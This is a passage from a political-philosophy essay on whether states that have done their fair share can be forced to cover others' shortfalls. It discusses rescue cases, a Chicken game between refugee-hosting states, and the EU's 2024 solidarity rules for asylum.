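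Hanisch objects that force is unnecessary in a society of beneficent people, because all they lack is information. An agency could tell each person how much to give and refund any money the scheme did not use. Hanisch admits that the agency would need implausibly detailed knowledge, but so would a government that set compulsory contributions. Hanisch then allows for a little selfishness, with an example in which ten people each owe $10 toward a $100 scheme and one of them keeps her money. The other nine can each pay slightly more than $11 so that their $90 is not wasted. Hanisch expects that beneficent people would do so as long as refusals stayed rare, but concedes that the scheme would break down if refusals became common.

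This reply works only because the nine cover the tenth person's share. It may show that forcing her is not strictly necessary, but it doesn't show that she could fairly complain if the others did force her. It would be odd to spare her a $10 levy by having people who were already paying their share pay more. The levy may still pass Gilabert's test, which requires only that force contribute strongly to the result.

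Buchanan's argument assumes an enforcer who can reach the people whose contributions matter. States outside a regime are often out of reach, and how much of the argument still holds then depends on what the members can achieve without them. Suppose that ten states each owe $10 million a year for fishery patrols, that the patrols are useless without the full $100 million, and that three of the ten cannot be reached. If the seven members enforce shares of $10 million against one another, they collect $70 million and waste it, which is what enforcement was supposed to prevent. If they instead enforce payments of about $14.3 million each, the patrols go ahead and each member has the assurance that Buchanan wanted.

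So the argument can hold without the outsiders, but it then supports enforcing whatever sum makes the scheme work and gives no reason to stop at the fair share. It still has a limit, because, as Buchanan observed in later work, people traditionally understand duties of beneficence to lapse when helping would be unduly burdensome.

The argument is weaker where contributions add up independently. A state that opens a hundred places for refugees shelters a hundred people whatever its neighbours do, so it needs no assurance that its effort will count. The argument also fails where outsiders can undo the members' work. States in a fishing agreement can make one another catch less, but if an outsider's fleet takes every fish they leave, enforcement among the members cannot assure them that their effort will count.

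### The puzzle of enforceability

In *A Puzzle of Enforceability*, Christian Barry and Emily McTernan (2022) call a duty *enforcement-apt* if its bearer can be liable to forcible interference when nothing less will ensure that she complies. She is liable, roughly, if the force does not violate her rights. Some people accept that a spouse in a monogamous marriage has a duty to be faithful but deny that anyone may compel fidelity. More controversially, some say the same about duties to help people in severe need. Barry and McTernan consider three explanations of why duties might differ in this way.

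One strategy is to look for a feature of the duty itself that makes it enforceable. They consider a range of candidates and find none plausible. The marriage example alone counts against the most obvious ones. Importance doesn't explain enforceability, since fidelity matters far more to most couples than a $50 debt, yet a court may enforce the debt and not fidelity. The distinction between refraining and helping doesn't explain it either, because the state may enforce the duty to pay tax, which is a duty to contribute, but not fidelity, which is a duty to refrain. Nor does precision, as few duties are more precise than the duty not to have an affair.

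A matching right does not seem to be enough to make a duty enforceable, since a betrayed spouse appears to have had a right to fidelity. Gilabert gives the example of a friend who has promised to meet you at the cinema. You have a right that he turn up, but there may not be even a prima facie case for forcing him to go. Gilabert's definition keeps the friend's promise out of the domain of justice by listing enforceability as a separate condition alongside the right, but this does not solve Barry and McTernan's puzzle.

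Another objection is that force would defeat the duty's purpose. In *Expressive Duties Are Demandable and Enforceable* (2024), Romy Eskens distinguishes three things people may mean by calling a duty unenforceable. They may mean that force could never bring about compliance, that it would defeat the purpose of the duty, or that it would be a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning a wrong that special circumstances might justify. Many writers on gratitude mean the second, since thanks given under threat seem worthless. Eskens doubts even this, and argues that an insincere apology can sometimes discharge a duty to apologise. The worry is slight for the burdens that states share. Refugees need somewhere safe to live, and a government can meet that need even if it does so grudgingly.

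Eskens also distinguishes a type of duty from its instances. Duties not to harm are enforceable as a type, but there may be no means of enforcing one on a given occasion. A state's duty can therefore be of an enforceable type even if no one may enforce it in the case at hand.

Barry and McTernan's second strategy is to claim that every genuine duty is enforceable. Duties would then differ only in who may enforce them and how. For example, a wife may threaten to leave an unfaithful husband, but a stranger may not fine him. Barry and McTernan also find this strategy largely unsuccessful, and their own example suggests one difficulty. If fidelity were enforceable in principle, someone should be allowed to use some compulsion when persuasion fails, and the wife is surely the best candidate. Yet she may not lock her husband in the house. Her threat to leave is a doubtful case of enforcement, since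 she is free to leave anyway.

The two factors the strategy points to still matter for enforceable duties, even if it can't explain why some duties seem unenforceable. A bank may sue a customer who has stopped repaying a loan but may not beat him up, and his neighbour may do neither. Eskens holds that to enforce a duty permissibly, one needs at least standing and good evidence that the person will probably fail to do her duty. The second requirement rules out forcing someone who was about to act anyway.

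The third strategy appeals to the wider social costs of enforcing a whole class of duties. To enforce fidelity, a state would have to investigate people's private lives and give officials a power they could easily abuse. This resembles Mill's point that control can cause worse evils than it prevents. Barry and McTernan think the approach has some promise but note that it requires a controversial set of moral commitments.

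One of these is presumably that whether you may force someone can depend on how such force would affect everybody else. Suppose the wife could keep her husband faithful by turning a key, and nobody would ever find out or follow her example. The wider social harms would be gone, so the duty should become enforceable, but most people would still say that she wrongs him. A defender could reasonably reply that his own loss of freedom is a harm large enough to rule this out. But that reply no longer appeals to wider social harms, and it raises the old question of why a debtor's loss of freedom counts for so much less.

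The third strategy seems better suited to states, which have no private lives of that sort to protect. It implies that whether a duty is enforceable can depend on the institutions around it. The EU already has a court that imposes penalties and a budget it can deduct them from, so one more fine does little further damage. Where states could enforce a duty only by embargo or blockade, the retaliation and the precedent might do more harm than the original shortfall.

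### Questions for testing a claim to enforce

Barry and McTernan do not solve their puzzle. As long as no single feature makes a duty enforceable, anyone who wants to enforce one has to argue for it on several points, some of which matter more than others. The case fails if force would achieve nothing, but it may survive if nobody is entitled to the contribution, provided that Mill is right about rescue or Buchanan is right about collective goods.

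1. Does the agent really have this duty, and is there good evidence that it will not perform it unless others force it to?
2. Is anyone entitled to the performance, or does the case rest only on need or on the value of a shared good?
3. Is the duty definite enough for an enforcer to tell whether the agent has done it?
4. Would force secure the good or contribute strongly to it, given what agents beyond its reach are likely to do, and would milder means work as well?
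5. Would the cost to the agent be reasonable?
6. Does the would-be enforcer have standing, and are the means it would use permissible?
7. What would it cost everyone else if enforcing duties of this kind became a general practice?

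## Whether the enforceable duty stops at the fair share

David Miller holds that a compliant state's duty to do more than its fair share is humanitarian and therefore unenforceable. But he thinks the state acts selfishly if it refuses to help people who are still in dire need when it could do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Most of his critics agree that there is a duty to help, but disagree with him about whether it is a duty of justice and whether others may enforce it. An argument that succeeds on one of these points can fail on the other.

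### Miller's argument

One of the cases in *Taking up the slack?* is a rescue in which several people need help and it is reasonably clear how much each rescuer ought to do. To put numbers on it, imagine that a current is dragging six swimmers out to sea. Three bystanders are equally strong, so each ought to bring in two. One of them walks away. The others bring in two each, which leaves two swimmers in the water. A coastguard officer with a broken arm cannot help, but could threaten to fine the remaining bystanders unless they go back in. Applied to this beach, Miller's argument runs roughly as follows:

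1. The bystanders share a responsibility to prevent the deaths. They are not an organised body that could decide or act, so this responsibility has to become a set of duties for individuals.
2. Fairness settles what those duties are. Each bystander must rescue two swimmers, and this is a duty of justice, so the officer may enforce it.
3. A bystander who has rescued two swimmers has done all that justice requires of her.
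4. The man who walked away was free to stay. He alone is responsible for the injustice that remains.
5. Forcing another bystander back into the water would make her pay for his failure, although she has not failed at anything. That seems unjustifiable.
6. She therefore has no duty of justice to rescue a third swimmer.
7. She does have a humanitarian duty to do so, because the need is desperate and the cost to her is reasonable. The swimmers may complain if she refuses, but their main complaint is against the man who left.

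Miller applies this reasoning to refugees in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016). He thinks a government must carry out its duties of justice whatever its citizens prefer, but should take their wishes into account when deciding how far to go with humanitarian duties. He allows an exception for teams. If the bystanders were a lifeboat crew who had taken on the rescue together, the rest of the crew could have a duty of justice to cover for a member who walked off. He thinks states that face a flow of refugees are not such a team.

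The argument depends mostly on step 3. Step 2 sets the shares on the assumption that all three bystanders will do their part, and step 3 keeps those shares fixed even after that assumption proves false. Liam Murphy also keeps shares fixed, but he denies that there is any duty beyond them, whereas Miller denies only that the further duty is one of justice.

As Kugelberg and Stemplowska report, Miller defends step 4 on the ground that people who shirk are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree that blocks the way to the shore. If a tree had cut off the third bystander, the other two would presumably owe three rescues each. Stemplowska objects that duties to help cannot depend on whether the need arose innocently. She thinks nobody decent would help children orphaned by natural causes but deny any duty to those orphaned by murder. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who thinks wrongdoing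 leaves third parties with no duty at all, but less serious for Miller, who can say that the duty to children orphaned by murder is humanitarian.

Owen has a version of the objection that is harder for Miller to answer. People usually become refugees because a state has failed to protect them. If other states do all that justice requires by protecting their own residents and respecting everyone else's rights, then protecting refugees is already a matter of taking up the slack left by rogue states. Compliant states would then owe refugees no places as a matter of justice, yet Miller thinks that states do owe them a fair share of protection. He could reply that fair shares are counted from the point when people are in dire need and several states can help, whatever the cause. That is a sensible starting point, but by adopting it he would concede that one state's wrongdoing can give other states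 enforceable duties. He would then have to explain why further wrongdoing, by a state that refuses its share of places, cannot do the same.

### A duty to succeed

Owen mainly argues that states jointly owe refugees a remedy, and that a remedy has to work. Fairness is a reason to prefer one way of dividing the burden over another, but only among those that get refugees protected. If every compliant state stops at its fair share, the refugees bear the consequences of the group's failure to make its members comply. Owen thinks the states should bear them instead, because they owe the protection and are also responsible for securing compliance.

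Some joint debts work this way. Suppose three business partners owe a supplier $30,000 and one of them disappears. If the partners are jointly and severally liable, the supplier can collect the whole sum from the other two, who may then try to recover $10,000 from the missing partner. The two cannot refuse to pay more on the ground that each has already paid a $10,000 share. But partners normally accept this liability when they go into business together, which makes them more like Miller's lifeboat crew than strangers on a beach.

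Owen's example puts states somewhere in between. Children regularly get into trouble at a neighbourhood swimming spot, so the community requires adults to train as lifesavers and serve on a rota, five at a time. It could punish those who don't do their part, but chooses not to. One day thirty children are drowning. Three of the five adults rescue four each and go home. Owen holds that the other two, Alf and Ed, now have a duty of justice to rescue nine each, unless this would put their own lives at unreasonable risk. His reason is that they belong to the community that chose not to enforce the rota, so they cannot disown the result.

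This seems right if Alf was content with the lax rules. But suppose he argued for fines at every meeting and was outvoted each time. The failure to enforce the rota is then a better reason for making demands of his neighbours than of him. States that have pressed for penalties against shirkers could make the same argument. Owen would probably answer that Alf still belongs to a group that owes the children protection, however he voted. That may well be true, but then the demand on Alf rests mainly on the group's duty to the children, and the group's choice of rules adds little to it.

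Stemplowska agrees with Owen about refugees but doubts that his argument holds for collective duties in general. A university faculty owes its students marked exams, and parents may owe a school a tidy hall after an event. She doesn't think that the people who have done their part must finish the job in either case. The exam case is less clear than she suggests, since a faculty that left scripts unmarked would be failing its students, and most people would expect somebody to reassign the marking. She also reads the demand for effectiveness as a demand to take reasonable steps to succeed. This correction seems necessary, because otherwise Alf would fail in his duty if he did everything he could and the ninth child still drowned.

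In *Refugees, Economic Migrants and Weak Cosmopolitanism*, Owen also argues that even on Miller's own premises, justice requires more of states than Miller admits. Weak cosmopolitanism is roughly the view that everyone's claims count morally, though people may do more for their compatriots than for strangers.

Owen offers less on enforcement. According to Stemplowska, Owen originally held that penalties could push a compliant state to do more only where force could not get the shirkers to do their share, and only if the shirkers faced proportionally heavier penalties. Hoesch then questioned whether international institutions, many of whose members are shirking states, have any right to coerce a state that has done its part. Owen calls this a reasonable point under current conditions. He also grants that his claim that others may coerce compliant states would face a problem if states, unlike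 the neighbours, do not form a community able to make collective choices. He maintains that the compliant state still has its duty of justice.

The result is a duty of justice that perhaps nobody may enforce at present. Gilabert's definition allows for such a duty, but Miller's view does not, because he treats enforceability as the mark of justice.

### Dire need

Miller's view has an odd consequence when the number of bystanders changes. If a woman is alone on the beach with four drowning swimmers, all of whom she could easily save, her fair share is the whole rescue, so the officer may presumably force her to save all four. If three more bystanders arrive and then leave without helping, her fair share falls to one swimmer, and the officer may force her to save only that one. The arrival of three people who did nothing has reduced the swimmers' protection, even though they need her just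 as badly and the work is no harder.

Stemplowska's argument from dire need avoids this result. She holds that the only defence against a duty to relieve dire need is that the burden would be unreasonable. Having to do more than the people who left is unfair, but unfairness alone does not make an otherwise reasonable burden unreasonable. She quotes the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who observes that the grounds for saving the extra person are the same as if he had been the only one in trouble, namely that he desperately needs help and it would be easy to give.

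The duty still has a limit. Beyond her fair share, a rescuer must take up the slack only until none is left or her total reaches the most that anyone could reasonably ask of her. Suppose the fair share of the woman on the beach is one rescue, and others have left three people unsaved. If she could reasonably be asked to save five people in total, she must save all three. If the most she could be asked to save is three, she must save two of them, and if it is one, she owes nothing beyond her share. Stemplowska does not try to set this maximum, so her argument does not determine how much a particular state must add.

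Stemplowska supports the argument by comparing duties to help with duties not to harm. If you see somebody poison a glass of water, you must not hand it to a thirsty person, though you could have done so before. Another person's wrongdoing has changed your duty, and Stemplowska sees no reason why duties to help should be less responsive to wrongdoing. Miller might answer that leaving a glass on the table takes almost no effort, whereas taking up the slack requires time and effort from the rescuer. But that objection concerns the size of the burden, which her argument already takes into account.

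Of the replies to Miller, this one supports enforcement most directly. Its premise is that whatever entitles the officer to compel a lone bystander also entitles him to compel one whom the others have deserted. A Kantian who thinks the officer may compel neither bystander has no reason to be persuaded. Miller cannot hold that view, because he already allows the officer to enforce the first two rescues. Stemplowska concludes that the duty to take up slack is always enforceable, and that even states that have shirked may sometimes use coercion to enforce it.

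Her argument does less to show that the duty is one of justice. A duty based on need could be enforceable even if no one has a right to its performance, as may be true of Mill's duty to save a life. Stemplowska does think refugees are entitled to help, even from states that did nothing to cause their plight, but that is a further claim. She also restricts the argument to dire need. If one state overfishes and the others lose some income, she has given no reason to force the others to cut their own catches further, unless coastal villages are about to go hungry.

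### Two sets of obligations

The philosopher Anja Karnein accepts more of Miller's argument than Stemplowska does. She grants that taking up the slack is unfair and that responsibility stays with those who shirked, but thinks there can still be a duty to do it, because what people owe to someone in need is separate from their relations with others who share the duty. The woman who stayed on the beach has good reason to blame the man who left, but his leaving is not the swimmers' fault and does not obviously reduce what she owes them.

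If Karnein is right, step 6 of Miller's argument does not follow from step 4. The inference works only if the man's responsibility for the remaining swimmers leaves none for anyone else. Finley's case of three drowning children and two adult swimmers of unequal strength suggests otherwise. Suppose the stronger swimmer saves nobody, and the weaker one, who could save two children with tremendous effort, stops after one. Finley thinks both adults have wronged both of the remaining children, because the stronger swimmer could have saved the pair and the weaker one could have saved either. One person's responsibility therefore need not reduce another's. Finley notes that the amount of wrongdoing a single emergency can produce has no upper limit as the number of potential rescuers grows.

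Finley calls the wrong that a shirker does to the other rescuers *burden dumping*. This wrong is easy to see when there is only one shirker, but when there are two, each has an excuse. In another of Finley's cases, six children are drowning and there are three rescuers, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. One rescuer saves three, and Smith and Jones save nobody. Jones points out that Smith was never going to help. If Jones had joined in, she and the willing rescuer would have saved three each, so her absence did not add to anybody's work, and Smith can say the same about Jones.

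Finley answers with an idea that Alvin Goldman developed for elections: everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory, even if no single vote decides it. Similarly, Jones contributes to the extra burden if her failure and Smith's are together enough to impose it, and if she had a fair opportunity to do her part. The second condition protects people who are willing to help but can't. Suppose that a poisoned man needs two ingredients for an antidote, and Smith and Jones have one each. If Jones rushes hers over while Smith keeps his, only Smith is responsible for the death, but if neither is willing to help, both are responsible. Finley applies this reasoning to a case in which Italy is doing all it can to rescue migrants at sea, and help from France or Spain alone would not reduce its burden. On this view, neither France nor Spain can use the other's failure to help as an excuse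 for its own.

This is most useful to Miller's dispute as an account of what shirkers owe. It gives Italy a ground for demanding compensation from France and Spain, but it does not show that anyone may force Italy to send out more ships. Finley assumes a duty to take up slack and asks who acts unfairly when somebody has to perform it. Karnein's distinction also leaves open whether a third party may intervene, because the rescuer's duty to the swimmers does not settle what authority the officer has over her.

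Compensation could still make force easier to justify. Suppose an authority makes a compliant state spend €40 million to cover other states' shares. If the state is sure to get the money back, the payment is a compulsory loan. If it has a one-in-four chance of recovering the full amount and otherwise gets nothing, its expected loss is €30 million. The less likely recovery is, the less the state can be made to spend before the burden becomes unreasonable.

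### Refugees at the border

Hoesch's position lies between Miller's and Owen's. He thinks a state that has done its fair share must still accept refugees on its territory or at its borders, unless it can transfer them to a safe country that has done less of its share. He bases this on the principle of *non-refoulement*, which forbids states to send refugees back, directly or indirectly, to places where they would be in danger. But he also allows a state that has done its share to use border policies to stop more refugees from arriving, so long as this does not coerce other states into carrying a heavier burden than its own.

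Stemplowska tests this with a lake divided into ten zones. Ten people are drowning, and each of ten rescuers must save anyone who reaches his zone. A rescuer who has already saved one person may fence off his zone if the other zones stay open, even if he knows that the other nine rescuers will save nobody. Stemplowska finds this unacceptable, though she allows that Hoesch might reject such a harsh reading. A milder reading, on which rescuers may fence out only people who are already safe elsewhere, avoids the problem but gives up most of the protection for compliant states.

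Owen objects that the rule favours states with convenient geography. A distant country can close the routes to its territory after taking its share, but a country next door to a collapsing state cannot stop people from arriving this way. Unless everyone complies or some distant states take more than their share, the neighbour ends up with a very heavy burden.

### Miller's best answer

Miller can accept much of what his critics say, since he has always held that compliers ought to help and that people in need may complain if they don't. He only needs to insist that force requires a further justification. People normally become liable to force by failing to do their part, and the woman who has rescued two swimmers has done hers. If the officer can catch the man who left, he should force him to go back instead. Even if the man is out of reach, forcing the woman uses her efforts to make up for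 his wrong. When a state is forced, its citizens also lose a decision that Miller thinks they should help to make.

This answer is strongest when the demands are large and recurring. A state that had to cover for others every year, in amounts that depended on how little they chose to do, would lose control of part of its budget to the least cooperative countries. The answer is much weaker for a single easy rescue. If going back into the water would take the woman ten minutes and save two lives, it is hard to believe that the officer wrongs her by threatening a fine. Forcing her to do more would probably wrong her at some point, but Miller's argument gives little reason to think that this point is her fair share.

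### Rewarding free-riders

Another reason for stopping at the fair share is that a duty to do more might encourage others to do less. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that if people recognised a duty to take up slack, even someone inclined to contribute could hold back and leave the work to "those with tenderer consciences". Making the duty enforceable might worsen this problem, because shirkers could then rely on enforcement instead of other people's consciences.

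A small game shows how. Two groups of refugees need shelter, and states A and B each have a fair share of one group. Sheltering a group costs the host 3. Each group that finds shelter is worth 4 to both states, wherever it lives, because both want the refugees safe and the region calm. A state that helps takes its own group and any group the other leaves. A state that refuses takes nobody. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

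| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A refuses** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both help, each gains 8 from the two groups and gives up 3, which leaves 5. If only A helps, it gives up 6 and is left with 2, while B gains 8 and gives up nothing. This is a game of Chicken, because each state would rather refuse if the other helps, but would rather help than have both refuse.

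Suppose that B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A will help. B can expect 2.9 from helping and 2.4 from refusing, so it helps. It would do better to refuse if it put the chance above 40 per cent. Now suppose that A has an enforceable duty to do whatever B leaves undone. B then knows that A will help, so it refuses, because refusing gives it 8 and helping gives it 5. All the refugees are still safe, but A does all the work.

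If A instead takes one group and will not take a second under any circumstances, B gets 4 by refusing and 5 by helping, so it helps. This supports a cap at the fair share only if B believes that A would keep to its refusal. But if B refuses anyway, A gets 1 by leaving the second group without shelter and 2 by taking it in, so B can expect A to give in. Miller's view cannot make A's refusal more credible, because it gives A a humanitarian duty to take the second group. If A reliably acts on that duty, B has as much reason to refuse as it would if the duty were enforceable. The objection therefore counts against Miller's own position to the extent that states do what he thinks they ought to do.

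Penalties for shirkers deal with the problem more directly. If B has to pay more than 3 whenever it refuses, helping becomes its best choice again, even though A remains bound. The penalty has to exceed 12 if there is only a one-in-four chance of collecting it. If no one can penalize B, A can put pressure on B only by leaving people without shelter.

Chahboun is more concerned with the race to commit to refusing before the game starts. Chahboun argues that this race pushes states into hasty decisions based on poor information, so the duty to take up slack is practicable in fewer conditions than people had assumed. Chahboun also argues that these incentives threaten the reciprocity required for duties of justice to arise, which casts doubt on whether the duty is enforceable.

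Stemplowska has defended the duty against the charge that it has perverse consequences, and the condition she places on force partly answers Chahboun's practical worry. She holds that having done one's share is no defence against proportionate enforcement if fewer refugees would get help without that enforcement. This condition would not support forcing compliant states if doing so led so many others to shirk that fewer refugees found shelter overall. She reasons similarly about rescues at sea. She accepts that they encourage dangerous crossings, but thinks that whether this is regrettable depends on whether people would otherwise stay safely at home or face similar or worse dangers.

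The reciprocity argument is more persuasive for some regimes than for others. States that limit their fishing for mutual benefit can fairly claim to owe less restraint to partners who show none. Refugees have not broken any bargain, so some states' failure to do their share is a poor reason for the others to owe refugees less.

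## Whether anyone can claim the extra effort as a right

When some states leave work undone, the others may have to do more, but whether anyone can demand the extra effort or only ask for it is a separate question. On Laura Valentini's account in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, a duty is one of justice only if somebody has a claim-right to its performance, which the holder or someone acting for her may enforce. Otherwise it is a duty of beneficence, however much is at stake.

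In both versions of Valentini's example, Jenny ought to give food to Carl. In the first, she runs a delivery service for disabled people, and Carl, who depends on it, has paid for his meals. The food is already morally his, so he may demand it, and the state may make Jenny deliver it. In the second, Jenny is travelling in a poor country and meets a malnourished Carl. She would act wrongly if she passed him by, but he can only ask for her help, and he should be grateful if he gets it.

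The enforcement that goes with a claim can be mild. If a friend who promised to help you move house tries to back out, you may threaten to be unavailable the next time he needs you. Valentini counts that threat as enforcement, so she can treat a broken promise between friends as a small injustice, whereas Gilabert's definition leaves some of these promises outside justice.

### Two universities

Valentini imagines a decent university that fails its students in small ways. Contracts give the staff rigid tasks, so nobody covers for a lecturer who is unexpectedly away, and the university sometimes cancels classes or returns marks late. More flexible contracts would fix this, and each staff member owes the students a fair share of the work needed to secure such contracts. Seventy per cent of the staff campaign for the change and the rest take no interest. With some extra effort, the campaigners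 could persuade the administration on their own.

Valentini denies that they owe the students this effort. The students can complain about the university, and about the uninterested 30 per cent in particular, but she finds it implausible that the campaigners would violate anyone's rights by stopping at their share. If they carry on, the students should be grateful. (Gratitude is not much of a test by itself, since people also thank surgeons for operations they have paid for.)

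At her other university, everyone understands that colleagues cover for one another. Tom, a politics professor, cannot or will not attend an important meeting about reforming the marking system, so his colleague Sam must go instead, within reasonable limits. By taking a job that included covering for colleagues, Sam gave others the standing to demand it. This may explain why people disagree about Stemplowska's faculty with the unmarked exams. Those who think the remaining staff must finish the marking are probably picturing a department where covering for colleagues is part of the job.

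Valentini thinks the role of citizen, as a reasonably just state defines it, can bind people even though they don't usually choose their state as they choose an employer. A country with a republican idea of citizenship, which stresses civic virtue and participation, probably expects citizens to take up slack in reforming unjust institutions, but one with a liberal idea, which stresses private life and the separateness of individuals, probably doesn't. She suspects that the United Kingdom is closer to the liberal kind. If so, Britons who have done their share of reform don't owe their poor fellow citizens any further effort as a matter of justice, even though millions of people in the country live in persistent poverty.

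Valentini accepts that severe poverty makes the duty to help weightier, but she denies that it gives anyone a claim to the extra effort. A very weighty duty can still be one of beneficence, and the best way to fulfil it may be to do more than one's share of institutional reform.

### Justified force that still wrongs someone

Valentini and Miller both class a bystander's extra rescues as beneficence, but Valentini thinks enforceability is a poor test for justice. She holds that forcing bystanders who have done their share back into the water can be justified on balance, because lives are at stake. By Miller's enforceability test, the extra rescue would then be a duty of justice, although nobody has a claim to it. Valentini still considers the force a pro tanto wrong. She thinks whoever uses it should apologise to the bystanders for infringing their rights, and the people who shirked should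 ideally compensate them.

She refers here to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose best-known case of this kind is a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone thinks the hiker should have frozen to death, but most think he owes the owner for the furniture.

If forcing a compliant state to do more is like burning the furniture, an authority has to ask what it must repay as well as whether to act. The EU treats one relocation as equivalent to €20,000. At that rate, before an authority makes a compliant state take in another 1,000 people, it should know how it will collect €20 million from the states that refused and what it will do if they don't pay.

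Compensating the bystander for the whole cost is a problem because she already had a duty of beneficence to go back in at her own expense. If the officer forces her and she then gets her costs back, she ends up better off than a neighbour who went in unprompted and got nothing. The solution is probably to separate two debts. The man who walked away owes the cost of his share to whoever did it, whether or not they were forced. The officer owes the bystander something only for overriding her choice, and an apology may be enough.

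On this reading, force adds little to the burden, and Valentini's disagreement with Stemplowska becomes rather narrow, since they could agree about when to force a complier and disagree only about whether to apologise afterwards. For states, the apology might have some practical value. A government that has once done more than its share may worry that others will treat the larger contribution as its normal share, and a formal acknowledgement that it owed them less than it did would help to prevent this.

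### When doing one's share is pointless

Valentini also thinks that widespread shirking can cancel the duty to do even a fair share. She imagines John, a British shopkeeper who is ready to put money into social reform, although this would delay refurbishing his shop. Reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and about 70 per cent of the population will do nothing. John can be virtually certain that his money would be wasted, so justice does not require him to spend it. Similarly, a small country might postpone work on its own infrastructure to help build a global institution, only for the other governments to pull out. If it can foresee this, it has no duty to start.

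This excuse covers only effort that other people's failures make useless, so it does not help free-riders.

Valentini sets some further limits. The effort's failure must be foreseeable to a reasonable person with a high degree of certainty, so mere doubt is not enough. People should signal that they are willing to do their share, unless even this would clearly be pointless, because everyone's silence gives everyone else a reason to expect failure. People who helped to cause an injustice may have to campaign against it even without hope of success, if that is the most credible way to express their regret. Without the cost of reform, John can easily afford to give Oxfam more than £200, which would have been a considerable sacrifice on top of that cost, so beneficence requires him to give more.

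The duty to signal is more important than Valentini's brief treatment suggests, at least for states. Suppose a project needs $10 million from each of six states. Ten states are willing to pay, but each expects the others to refuse, so nobody pays and each seems to have an excuse. If each instead promises $10 million on condition that five others do the same, the project goes ahead, and nobody has to pay if too few make the promise. Treaties often work this way, taking effect only once enough states have ratified them. The small country could also have made its contribution conditional, and a state that never made such an offer cannot easily argue that its effort would have been wasted.

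In Valentini's hardest case, a boulder traps a couple in a cave. Some tourists picnicking outside could move it together, but one person pushing alone would achieve nothing and might do harm. None of them is willing to help, and they all know this. A rescue team frees the couple hours later, but the lack of oxygen has damaged their brains. Valentini concludes that the tourists are bad moral agents but that none of them violated a duty to help with the rescue. There is no organised group to blame either, so nobody is responsible for the injuries.

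Finley's case of the two antidote ingredients has the same structure, but Finley holds both unwilling people responsible, which seems more plausible. Each tourist's excuse is that the others were unwilling, but each was also unwilling and so contributed to the others' excuse. A tourist who had been ready to push when the others were not would have a good excuse, and so would a state that had offered to do its share.

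The condition matters most for projects that need a minimum number of participants, and it seldom excuses a state from sheltering refugees.

### Whether the worst regimes ask the least

Valentini accepts that her view has an unpalatable implication. The more injustice results from noncompliance, the less justice requires of those still willing to comply. She softens this by noting that beneficence may require much of the same work. But the victims would still lose the standing to demand it. She also holds that duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence when the stakes are equal, so a government that had to choose between them could more easily put this work aside.

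The dependence on roles is more troubling between states. Valentini supposes that Denmark fails to do its share in building just global institutions, and that the United States could complete the work and save many lives with a little extra effort. Since the institutions do not exist yet, neither country has a role in them that requires it to cover for others. Both belong to the United Nations, but she describes it as a loose organisation of states, many of them hostile to one another, and thinks it far-fetched that membership carries such a duty. The United States may have a duty of beneficence to step in, but the world's poor can claim Denmark's share as a right only from Denmark.

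Citizens of a reasonably just state have some assurance that it defines their duties reasonably. Governments negotiating a treaty provide much less assurance of this, since they will have to carry out any duties they write into it. If they leave out a duty to cover shortfalls because they would rather not take it on, it is odd that refugees, who had no part in the negotiations, should have a weaker claim as a result.

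A natural duty might give people a claim to the extra effort. According to Valentini, the political theorist Michael Kates thinks the natural duty of mutual aid can require people to do more than their fair share when others have urgent needs, and he counts this as a demand of justice. She counts mutual aid as beneficence. But she accepts that the natural duty of justice gives people a claim that others do their fair share, even without a contract, so she has to explain why they would need a contract to claim more. She holds that others are entitled only to our fair share unless a contract or role adds to it. Owen disputes this, arguing that states jointly owe refugees effective protection.

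Her better argument is that it seems natural for a refugee to complain about the state that refused its share rather than the one that did its part. That is a good reason to think the refugee has a claim against the first state, but it doesn't rule out a further claim against the second. A supplier owed money by several business partners may be angriest with the one who disappeared and still collect the joint debt from the others.

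A claim must also specify what is owed, and natural duties do this poorly. *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group* argues that reasonable disagreement may undermine citizens' collective duty to promote just institutions, or leave them with conflicting duties to contribute. States have no higher authority to settle such disagreements. A doctoral thesis by Jelena Belic argues that they may not need one, because conventions can also coordinate them. If states had long and regularly made up for one another's shortfalls, each would at least know what the others expected.

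### What a treaty clause can add

States can settle much of this dispute in advance by consenting to a clause on shortfalls. The clause can set how much each member must add when others fail, which members may demand this extra effort, and what a state gets in return for it. A government that accepts the clause gives the other members a claim against it, much as Sam did by taking his job. Forcing that government to do the extra work would then no longer wrong it in Valentini's sense, provided the enforcement followed the agreed rules. But the clause binds only members, and they may give the claim to one another rather than to the people in need.

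The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1351 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) comes close to such a clause. It lets states combine relocations, money and help in kind as they like, because it treats these as equal in value. If the countries under pressure don't ask for the help in kind that a state has pledged, that state has to pay money instead.

A *responsibility offset* is a duty to take over asylum cases when relocation pledges fall too low. Suppose an asylum seeker enters the EU in Italy and travels on to Germany. Germany could normally ask Italy to take her back, but under an offset it examines her application itself. Because this duty stops at a state's fair share, it can change how the state contributes without making it do another state's part.

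The European Union's companion regulation on crises goes further by imposing a duty to take up slack, with some exceptions. It applies, for example, when mass arrivals overwhelm a country's well-prepared asylum system. If pledges then fall short of the relocations the country needs, the contributing states must take over cases until they have met the whole need, even if this takes them above their fair shares. A state that exceeds its share may deduct the extra cases from later contributions over five years.

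This credit resembles Valentini's compensation, but the states that shirked do not necessarily bear the burden of it. When the state uses its credit, it contributes less the next time. Unless others then give more, the countries under pressure, which may have done nothing wrong, receive less help.

### How the mechanism worked in 2026

The ordinary rules have applied since 12 June 2026. Ministers set the first pool at 21,000 relocations and €420 million, below the usual annual minimums of 30,000 and €600 million, partly because the rules would cover only about half the year. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision on the establishment of the Annual Solidarity Pool* (2025) lists each state's share and pledge, which can be grouped as follows:

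| States | Combined fair share | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, Greece, Italy, Spain | 24.9% | Could receive help and did not have to carry out their pledges |
| Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Poland | 11.8% | Excused in full |
| Hungary, Slovakia | 2.6% | Pledged nothing |
| The other 16 | 60.6% | Pledged contributions, with Estonia's share reduced |

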